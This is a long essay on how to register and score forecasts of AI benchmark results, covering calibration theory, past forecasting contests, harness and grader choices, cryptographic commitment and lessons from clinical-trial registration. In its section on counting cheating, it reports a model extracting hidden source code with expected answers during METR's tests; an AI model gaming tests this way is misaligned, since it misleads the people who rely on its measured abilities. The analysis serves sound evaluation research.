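A deeper weakness of calibration tests is that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass them. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treated forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the weather to make the forecaster fail. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule loses, because Nature can make it rain whenever the rule gives a chance of rain below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise. But a forecaster who can choose between forecasts at random wins if Nature has to set the weather before seeing the choice. Over a long enough run, the forecast probabilities come as close as the forecaster likes to the actual frequencies.

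The method tracks the error for each forecast value, meaning how far the number of rainy days differs from what the forecasts implied. Suppose it has rained two days more than implied on days with a 40% forecast, and one day fewer on days with a 50% forecast. The forecaster now chooses 50% with probability two-thirds and 40% with probability one-third. Rain would increase the error for 40% and reduce the error for 50%, and a dry day would do the reverse. With these odds the two effects nearly cancel on average, so large errors can't build up. The forecaster can always find two neighbouring forecasts like these, or one with no error to correct, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% or more than 100% of days.

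Someone forecasting benchmark scores could reach 90% coverage by an even simpler method, without knowing anything about the model. They start with any interval, widen it by nine points after every miss and narrow it by one point after every hit. The width can't grow or shrink for ever, so in the long run there must be about nine hits for each miss.

Adding more calibration tests doesn't solve the problem. Lehrer, in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, showed that a forecaster who knows the tests in advance can pass an infinite list of them at once, even every test that a computer could carry out. (No computer could run the method for passing that whole list.)

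### Harder tests to cheat

Foster and Vohra's result is only a limited threat to registered predictions, because their forecaster works by adjusting each forecast to earlier results over a very long run. A developer that registers 20 predictions for one model on the same day sees no results in between, so it cannot adjust this way.

The bookkeeping method also doesn't guarantee sharp forecasts. A tester can therefore compare the forecaster with a baseline that takes no expertise, such as "the best score will not change" or "the recent trend will continue". A common measure of skill is

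1 − (forecaster's average penalty / baseline's average penalty)

Skill is 0 for someone who only matches the baseline and 1 for someone who always gives the right answer with certainty. In the rainy city, the sharper forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.09/0.21, or 0.57, against a baseline forecast of 30% every day.

The baseline has to cover the same questions as the developer's predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive. A developer that registers predictions only for nearly solved benchmarks will have low penalties, but so will anyone who predicts no change on those benchmarks.

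Theorists have also constructed tests that resist manipulation. In one, the forecaster must give a probability for every possible sequence of results at the start. A real expert passes with high probability, while a bluffer fails on a substantial set of sequences, whatever random method they use. Other tests compare the predictions of two or more forecasters, and a bluffer can't prepare for a rival who knows the true probabilities. An AI developer could invite outsiders to register predictions of the same scores, and publish everyone's penalties.

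None of these tests solves the shortage of results. Suppose a developer releases four models a year and registers one 90% interval for each. An overconfident forecaster whose intervals contain only 70% of results has a 65% chance of missing at most once that year. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 95% chance, so one year of results hardly distinguishes the two. Twenty independent results would distinguish them fairly well but would take five years to collect. Distinguishing 90% coverage from 80% with the same reliability takes about 70 results, or more than 17 years.

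Proper scores can distinguish between forecasters sooner than coverage can because they use the size of each error. Suppose two forecasters register bell curves with the same centre, one with the correct width and one twice as wide. The first forecaster's logarithmic score is better by 0.32 per result on average, with a standard deviation of 0.53. After eight independent results, or two years of releases, the expected lead is about 1.7 standard errors, roughly what a one-sided test at the 5% level requires. Predicting 20 benchmarks for each release would speed this up by much less than a factor of 20, because errors in predicting one model's scores tend to be correlated.

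### Forecasts of MATH and MMLU

People have been making scored forecasts of AI benchmarks for about five years. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) reports the first results of a contest his research group opened in August 2021. Forecasters gave full probability distributions for the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They took part through Hypermind, a platform that usually pays forecasters under a proper scoring rule.

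For June 2022, they predicted 12.7% on MATH, a set of math contest problems on which the best score had been 6.9%. The result was 50.3%. On MMLU, the exam benchmark that later featured in GPT-4's release, they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far into the upper tails of the forecast distributions. A video benchmark improved somewhat faster than predicted, and a benchmark of images altered to fool classifiers improved somewhat more slowly, but neither miss was as extreme.

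Two of the four results were clear upward surprises. On MATH, a prediction of no change would have missed by only about six points more than the forecast did. The forecasters' confidence was the larger problem. If their 90% interval had been 8 to 20%, for instance, its interval score would have been 12 + 20 × 30.3, or 618. An interval of 0 to 100% would have received a better score of 100.

The timing was also unlucky, because Google's Minerva model, which raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50.3%, came out on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who expected a breakthrough but didn't know when it would come should have registered a distribution with a long upper tail.

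Hypermind's software capped how wide some distributions could be, so the published intervals may have been narrower than the forecasters wanted. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought there was about a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He didn't think it would have done so for MATH. A separate group, Samotsvety, had no such cap when Steinhardt paid it to forecast MATH for 2026. The score reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of its 2026 forecast.

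Some forecasts were more accurate the next year. In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own distributions for the June 2023 scores and explained his reasoning. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had a similar forecast, which he judged slightly better than his own. The Hypermind forecasters' distribution for MATH was narrower than his and still included the result, which a proper score would reward, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their forecast.

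Steinhardt got both predictions right, but an overconfident forecaster whose intervals contain the result only half the time would do the same one time in four. His written reasoning adds some evidence. He correctly expected larger models to bring most of the gain on MMLU, though on MATH he forgot that the next models would also train on more data.

### A tournament and a survey

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was broader. Its 169 participants in 2022 included experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. The tournament asked 172 questions, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 whose answers became known.

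The institute reports the probability that each group gave to the outcomes that happened, rather than the coverage of its intervals.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

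The logarithmic score combines these into one figure per group. If we treat each group's probabilities as a single forecaster's, the average surprisal is 2.2 bits for the experts and 3.7 bits for the superforecasters, so the experts did better. But the four outcomes all depend on the same technology, so they provide little more evidence than one or two independent tests would.

At least one forecast's upper limit was too low. According to Steinhardt, the superforecasters' early forecast for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, but the best score had passed that by June 2023. The superforecasters raised their forecast in the tournament's final stage, after most people had heard of Minerva.

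These participants expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture by 2024 than the world achieved, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the individual forecasters failed to beat two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and one that assumed the trend would continue. The baselines had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change baseline, but it did not beat the trend baseline.

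The best evidence on how often forecasters' intervals contain the actual result comes from a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses answers from 421 people, most of whom found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. Many worked in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. About a third of each question's respondents also gave an 80% interval.

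| Question | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
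| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 80% intervals contained the result, which is almost perfect calibration. This is weaker evidence than hundreds of intervals suggest, because there were only five results and a single unexpected model could have made many people's intervals miss at once. The share of intervals that contained the OSWorld result may also have been calculated before a correction, as Epoch AI first reported that result as 66.3%. Coverage alone doesn't show whether the intervals were narrow enough to be useful.

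The survey's medians also compare well with a statistical method. On RE-Bench, the survey's median was almost exactly right, while the curves that Pimpale and colleagues fitted to release dates predicted 0.73 for about the same time. The two forecasts were nearly identical and too high on SWE-bench Verified, and both were too low on Cybench. Some survey respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench because it tests hacking, so their error was partly about what developers would report.

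OpenAI's o3 model appeared while the survey was collecting answers, and Epoch AI found that respondents overreacted to it slightly. The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result before o3 appeared and about 10% above it afterwards.

The same people did worse when the question was about danger levels. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical and biological threats, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. These medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, though three events are too few to show a lack of skill.

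### Forecasts for 2026

More recent benchmark forecasts have again been too low. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast.

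The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. The test set had 15, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The standard error of a 33% score on 15 problems is 12 points, so the result is about 1.6 standard errors above 14%. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the previous four leading models had each solved one problem but together had solved three different ones. The institute's summary gives the panel's medians without intervals, so the result shows an underestimate but not necessarily a capability surprise.

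In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model can complete with a given probability. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median forecast for the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

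METR's next round of measurements appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The working week presumably refers to a 50% success rate, METR's usual headline measure. If the 80% horizon grew at the same rate from May, it would now be about ten hours, three times what the panel expected. That figure is an extrapolation, and METR's set of tasks has changed since the panel answered.

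The institute's summary again gives no intervals for the end-2026 horizon, but another forecaster gave percentiles. Early in 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, this forecaster predicted a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15. In the follow-up post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the forecaster judged this too low, and a working week of 40 hours is well above the median. But even when forecasts are sound, results should exceed the median about half the time.

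Such forecasts are hard to score because the result is uncertain too. Lee (*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, a range that contains both 15 and 24 hours. If that had been the final result for the year, nobody could have said whether the forecast of 24 hours was too high or too low.

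### Overestimates on real research work

The evidence points the other way for ordinary work inside AI companies. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates from company data that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

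Part of each gap comes from different ways of timing a task. METR counts how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Even after allowing for the full factor of ten, the index-based estimates would still be three to four times too high and the AI 2027 scenario more than ten times too high.

OpenAI's own figures are evidence of a gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That puts OpenAI's 50% horizon somewhere around two or three hours, compared with the working week on METR's tasks. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. These are large gains for seven months, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026)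 reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over.

None of these overestimates counts as a missed interval, because the index extrapolation and the AI 2027 scenario are single curves with no intervals around them. The curves also rest on tasks that a computer can check, and such tasks suit current models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

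So the same forecaster could have been too cautious about benchmarks and too bold about research work in the same year. To find out whether developers make both mistakes, someone would have to collect registered intervals for both kinds of task and score them separately.

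## What must be fixed and time-stamped beforehand

The resolution rule fixes the test set-up when a developer registers a prediction. The set-up can change the result by more than the width of a reasonable prediction interval, so a developer that left it open could choose it after seeing the result.

### What the resolution rule has to settle

The table gives a possible rule for the invented coding test on which a developer registered 55 to 65%.

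| Item | Example of an entry | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The first version on public sale, with its usual safety filters | The developer tests several versions and reports the one that fits |
| Prompts | The exact text, attached | A change of wording alters how the model goes about the task |
| Tools | A command line, no web access | The model looks up the answers |
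| Computing budget | One attempt per problem, 1 million tokens, highest reasoning setting | Extra attempts or tokens raise the score |
| Harness | A named program and its version number | Different memory settings produce very different scores |
| Grader | The benchmark's own tests; after ten failed connections, an answer counts as wrong | A faulty grader rejects correct answers, or testers drop awkward cases |
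| Cheating | An outside reviewer labels it, and it counts as failure | Testers choose the treatment that suits the prediction |
| Test-set version | Version 2.1, all 200 problems | Corrections change the score of an unchanged model |
| Contamination check | A gap of over 15 points between old and newly written problems voids the result | Leaked questions pass for ability |
| Deadline | 30 days after release | The developer keeps adjusting the set-up until the score fits |

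These ten items combine the practices of several testers and don't come from one published rule. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, covers many of them in its testing policy. It posts a configuration file for each model with the reasoning settings and token limits, leaves tools off unless the file lists them, and uses a single run instead of an average. To detect leaks, it compares scores on its public tasks with scores on tasks it keeps mostly private. It also commits to publishing results within 30 days of a model's release.

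A written policy helps only if the testers follow it. ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but its published runs of GPT-6 Astra on its latest benchmark cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. ARC Prize may have had good reasons to spend more, but a prediction that assumed the cap would not have applied to any of these runs.

### Two harnesses for the same games

That benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The score reflects how efficiently a model solves them compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

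With the Standard harness, the model has to decide which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories into summaries, using features that OpenAI built for its own models. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
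| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

If OpenAI had registered a prediction of 55 to 70% without naming a harness, it could have cited one column to claim it was correct, while a critic could have cited the other to claim the model scored far higher than predicted. Naming the Standard harness would not have been enough, because scores with it range from 17.5 to 62.7%. A forecaster also cannot assume that more reasoning always helps, since Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little.

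The choice of harness was already in dispute before Astra's release. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI's staff found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

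OpenAI argued that tests should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a minimal interface, the same for every company, allows a fair comparison between models. Both choices are sensible for different purposes. But OpenAI made its argument after a disappointing score, and nobody can know whether it would have objected to the harness after a good one. A developer can avoid the suspicion that its score influenced its preference by choosing the harness in advance, or by registering a separate interval for each harness.

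Comparing scores from the two harnesses also misled people about how far Astra had advanced. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, to scores from different harnesses. Astra's 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the gain was about 55 points instead of 92. That is still a huge gain, but anyone who used the mixed comparison to judge a registered forecast would have been off by about 37 points.

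### How to count cheating

METR had a similar difficulty in June 2026, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. METR (2026) says a model is cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same harness, and the time horizon estimate depends almost entirely on how testers treat those attempts.

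| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This may give too low an estimate, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting cheating attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

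A forecast of 8 to 24 hours under METR's standard method would have been correct, since that method gave 11.3 hours. Under the other two treatments, the same result would have been a large upward surprise. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so a resolution rule also needs a clause for results that the tester doesn't consider robust. The simplest clause would void the prediction and require the number of void predictions to be published, so that a developer can't discard wrong predictions unnoticed.

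A rule that cheating counts as failure should also define cheating and name who looks for it, because someone has to find the cheating before it can be counted. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording influence how often models cheat, which is another reason to fix both in advance.

The person who judges whether a prediction came true should be free to publish the result. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post about it. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. A developer with that power over its own prediction's result could hide an embarrassing miss.

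### Corrections to FrontierMath

A benchmark can change between the prediction and the test. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revision addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. In Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

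Removing problems can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model had solved 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the old version, or 42%. If it had failed all seven of the removed problems and no corrected problem affected its results, it would score 20 out of 41, or 49%, on the new version. A developer's registered prediction of 38 to 46% would have been correct in May but too low in July.

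Smaller changes had come earlier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a tenfold increase in the token budget in November 2025, after models increasingly ran out of tokens. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a faulty grader for one Tier 4 problem and an error in the statement of another. GPT-5.2 Pro solved both problems, together worth about four points on this test, after Epoch AI corrected the errors.

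Technical failures can also affect a score. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected eight of the 48 problems. Epoch AI sent those straight to grading, which usually meant they were marked wrong. Grok 4 scored 2%, so the rule for failed connections could have affected the result much more than the model's ability did.

If a test is corrected after the prediction is registered, a reasonable compromise is to use the registered version to decide whether the prediction missed, and to report the corrected score next to it. This avoids judging the forecaster on a version they couldn't have known about, while still showing the result with known errors fixed. If the errors are serious enough to make the old score meaningless, the outside tester can declare the prediction void.

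The rule must also state who has access to the questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. A prediction by OpenAI would be more convincing for the part it can't see, although its access doesn't show that it trained on the problems. Epoch AI also warns that OpenAI's published scores may differ from Epoch's because OpenAI used a different harness, more computing power or a different subset of problems.

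### Proving that a prediction came first

A developer may be unwilling to publish a prediction immediately, since competitors could learn from it how large the next model is. The developer can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the prediction, then use it to prove what the prediction was once the prediction is revealed. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string.

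The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer writes the prediction and its full resolution rule in a file.
2. It adds a long random string to the file.
3. It computes the hash and publishes it somewhere that fixes the date independently, such as a newspaper or a public registry.
4. After the test, it publishes the file. Anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches.

The random string in the second step prevents anyone from guessing the prediction and confirming it against the hash. Only 5,050 intervals have different whole-number ends between 0 and 100%, so if the rest of the wording is predictable, a competitor could hash every version in well under a second and see which one matches. A random string of 128 bits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, which is too many to try.

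The hash also makes later changes to the prediction detectable. To change the predicted range from 55–65% to 65–75% without detection, the developer would need a second file with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to produce one for SHA-256.

A dated hash of a prediction file proves that the file existed by that date, but not that the developer didn't yet know the result. A company could test its model on Monday, publish the hash on Tuesday and announce the score a month later. OpenAI's GPT-4 predictions are weaker evidence for the same reason.

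One remedy is to register the prediction before pretraining starts, though outsiders usually can't see when that happens. Another is to have an outside tester keep the questions private and run the test only after receiving the prediction. The developer then can't know the result beforehand, though it can still roughly estimate the score from similar public questions, as OpenAI could from the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

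### Contradictory commitments and missing failures

Publishing a hash doesn't prevent a developer from making many predictions and revealing only the best one. Suppose a developer publishes ten hashes, each of a file predicting a different ten-point range, from 0–10% to 90–100%. Whatever the model scores, one file will contain a correct prediction with a genuine date. Outsiders who see only that file will think the developer foresaw the result.

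The developer can also register 20 honest predictions and reveal only the 12 that came true, which makes its public record look perfect. Hashing a vague prediction doesn't make it testable.

Depositing the files with an outside body would deal with most of this. The body would receive the full text in confidence, number each prediction, and immediately publish how many there were. It would accept only one current prediction for each score, keep every revision, and release all the files on a date set at the start, even if the developer no longer wanted that. Developers could still deposit contradictory predictions with different bodies, so each developer would have to name the body it would use in advance.

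In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) judged a registered research plan accessible enough to check only if it was permanent, read-only, time-stamped, public, easy to identify, and stored by a third party. A hash of the plan on the developer's own website fails at least the third-party condition, and the plan itself isn't public until the developer releases the file.

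### How medicine and psychology keep to their plans

Medical researchers have registered clinical trials for more than 20 years, partly to stop outcome switching. For example, researchers might plan to measure deaths, find no difference, and then report a change in blood pressure as though that had been their aim. Registration requires them to name their outcomes at the start.

For the COMPare project, a team at Oxford (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each report with those in the trial's protocol or registry entry, and accepted any change that the report declared. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) still had discrepancies that called for a correction.

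The trial researchers had named 97 primary outcomes, the ones that mattered most, and correctly reported 76% of them. They correctly reported only 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes without indicating that these were new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs. Some editors disagreed with the standard itself. The *New England Journal* said it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results.

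The editors are right that some discrepancies are harmless, and the team did not try to judge which ones affected a trial's conclusions. But all five journals had publicly endorsed the reporting guidelines that forbid undeclared changes. For AI developers, too, registering predictions won't be enough. Someone has to compare each result with the registered text, which took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial, and needs a place to publish what they find.

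The six-week sample was small, but larger reviews have found similar results. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 70 articles covering 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical, and estimated that 29 to 37% of studies (the confidence interval) have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. The prediction interval for one further article was 10 to 68%, so the rate varies greatly between groups of studies. Many of the articles also didn't record whether researchers had disclosed the changes or which version of the registration was used for the comparison. An AI registry could avoid the second problem by keeping every version and marking which one results should be compared with.

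Clinical trials are also commonly registered late. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* reports that 92 of 559 published trials (16.5%) were registered only after the study was complete. Another 74 had given no clear primary outcome. A third of the 389 trials that had named a clear primary outcome in time changed it.

*Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 trials in digestive and liver medicine, and in 32 of those 76 the researchers had changed when they measured the outcome. If a benchmark prediction has no deadline, a developer can likewise change when the model is tested.

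Psychology researchers who preregister a study usually follow only part of the plan. Claesen and colleagues examined studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. They had to set aside 11 of the 38 plans because the final version was unclear or essential details were missing. Of the other 27 studies, two followed their plans fully, one disclosed every deviation, and 24 had at least one deviation that the article didn't fully disclose.

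Some of these changes were trivial, but 12 studies had undisclosed changes to the rules for excluding participants, and 13 to the statistical analysis. The AI equivalents would be dropping attempts in which the model cheated or the connection failed, and changing how the score is calculated.

Selective reporting of hypotheses in psychology is an even closer parallel. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the articles that followed. Of the studies, 52% left out at least one registered hypothesis, 57% added one, and 18% reversed the direction of one. A developer that registers 20 predictions and discusses only 12 would be doing much the same as the studies that left out hypotheses.

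Preregistration's effect on what researchers find is less clear. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. They expected to find fewer positive results among the preregistered studies but did not.

In registered reports, reviewers assess a study's plan before researchers collect any data, and journals promise to publish accepted studies whatever the outcome. In one comparison, 44% of results in registered reports were positive, compared with 96% in ordinary publications. Part of the difference may come from the kinds of hypotheses that researchers choose to submit. But it suggests that an outside body should do more than store a developer's prediction. It should also review the rule for deciding whether the prediction came true before the test, and commit to publishing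 the result.

### Forecasting when a small model learns to copy

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, followed many of these practices. The experiment tried to predict when during training a small language model acquires induction, which here means the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, the model should predict "B" when "A" appears again.

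Researchers already knew that an internal component that attends to the previous token tends to form before induction appears. Howe trained 30 tiny models with identical settings but different random starting values. The models acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. The component's strength passed a fixed threshold about 975 steps earlier, and the models passed it in close to the same order as they later acquired induction.

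Howe turned this into a rule that predicts induction will appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the signal passes 0.10. The interval has a nominal level of 90%, and its width of 300 steps is about a sixth of the full range of arrival times, so the forecasts were reasonably sharp. Under the resolution rule, induction counted as present once the model's advantage on repeated text reached a fixed level in two successive checks. An earlier definition, half of each run's own maximum, had failed because a single odd value late in training could distort it.

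Howe then fixed the rule, published it, and trained ten new, wider models on less repetitive data. All ten acquired induction within the predicted interval. In a second blind test, with a different artificial language, nine out of ten did.

A rule with a true coverage of 74% would score ten out of ten about 5% of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. By the usual one-sided 95% standard, a score of ten out of ten is therefore consistent with any true coverage above about 74%. Pooling both tests gives 19 out of 20 and raises that limit only to about 78%. Howe had set the pass mark for the first test at seven out of ten, which a rule with 70% coverage would reach about two-thirds of the time, so the actual results are better evidence than the fact that the rule passed.

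Howe also checked for false alarms, using models that could not acquire the ability. Some were trained on data without repetition, and others had one layer instead of the two that induction needs. The rule gave no false alarms in the first 18 of these runs. By the same kind of calculation, the actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as 15%.

The rule then failed a harder test that Howe designed. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the signal appeared in all ten models that couldn't learn induction, so all ten were false alarms. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of copying in the model's behaviour, gave no false alarms. The paper reports no false alarms in 33 runs, but that total uses the stricter rule's results for the test the simple rule failed.

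The interval also failed when the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, was halved. This made the gap between signal and ability 2.27 times as long. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a proportion, predicting that the ability would appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step at which the signal appeared. The new rule was right five times out of five in a third blind test. But if the signal appears at step 5,500, the new interval is 1,375 steps wide, more than four times the old width, which makes five correct predictions less impressive.

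Howe's record is better than most, but outsiders can't fully verify its timing. Howe committed each rule to a public code repository before running the test. Each entry in such a repository has a hash that depends on the entries before it, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed if others hold a copy. But Howe's own computer supplies the dates, and no outside body held the plans, as Howe acknowledges. All the models ran on a single consumer graphics card, so outsiders have to trust that no one had tried the "new" runs beforehand. In Howe's favour, the paper lists its failed predictions, including those that damaged its main claim.

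Howe proposes this procedure as a minimum standard for anyone claiming to give early warning of an AI ability. The forecaster should state when the ability will arrive, give an interval, measure false alarms on models that can't acquire it, and freeze the forecasting rule before a blind test. Much of this would be hard for a leading AI company to do. Howe's experiment used two-layer models and artificial languages, and the forecasts were made partway through training, about 15% of the run before the ability arrived. A company usually trains one large model at a time, has no copies that are blocked from acquiring the ability, and knows of no early internal signal for most of the abilities that worry people.

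## What a developer gains by predicting badly

A company that registers a prediction about its own model can do a lot to make that prediction come true, because it builds the model, decides how hard to test it, picks the version to release and often reports the score itself. If a capability surprise would lead to awkward questions or a delayed release, the company can avoid the surprise by adjusting the prediction, the test or the model, without understanding the model any better.

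A developer could have reason to predict low on coding and high on hacking. A coding score far above the forecast is good advertising, while a hacking score far above it may attract a regulator's attention.

### Staying inside the interval

Suppose a developer's honest 90% prediction interval for its next model's score on a hacking test is 55 to 65%, and it wants to avoid an upward surprise. It could widen the registered interval to 45 to 85%, or shift it up to 60 to 70%. The interval score penalises both. If the developer's belief follows a bell curve, the expected penalty is about 12.5 for the honest interval, 40 for the wide one and 34 for the shifted one. But a high penalty matters less to a developer than a delayed release, so the interval score discourages bad predictions only if someone attaches consequences to high penalties.

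A developer can also register predictions only for benchmarks that are nearly solved. Someone else could choose the tests instead. Alan Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, imagines a regulator that writes its own tests, using tasks of the same general kind as the developer's but more varied. Chan also suggests a control group of forecasters who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. On easy benchmarks, this group would do about as well as the developer. Chan leaves open whether regulators have the expertise and money to run such a scheme.

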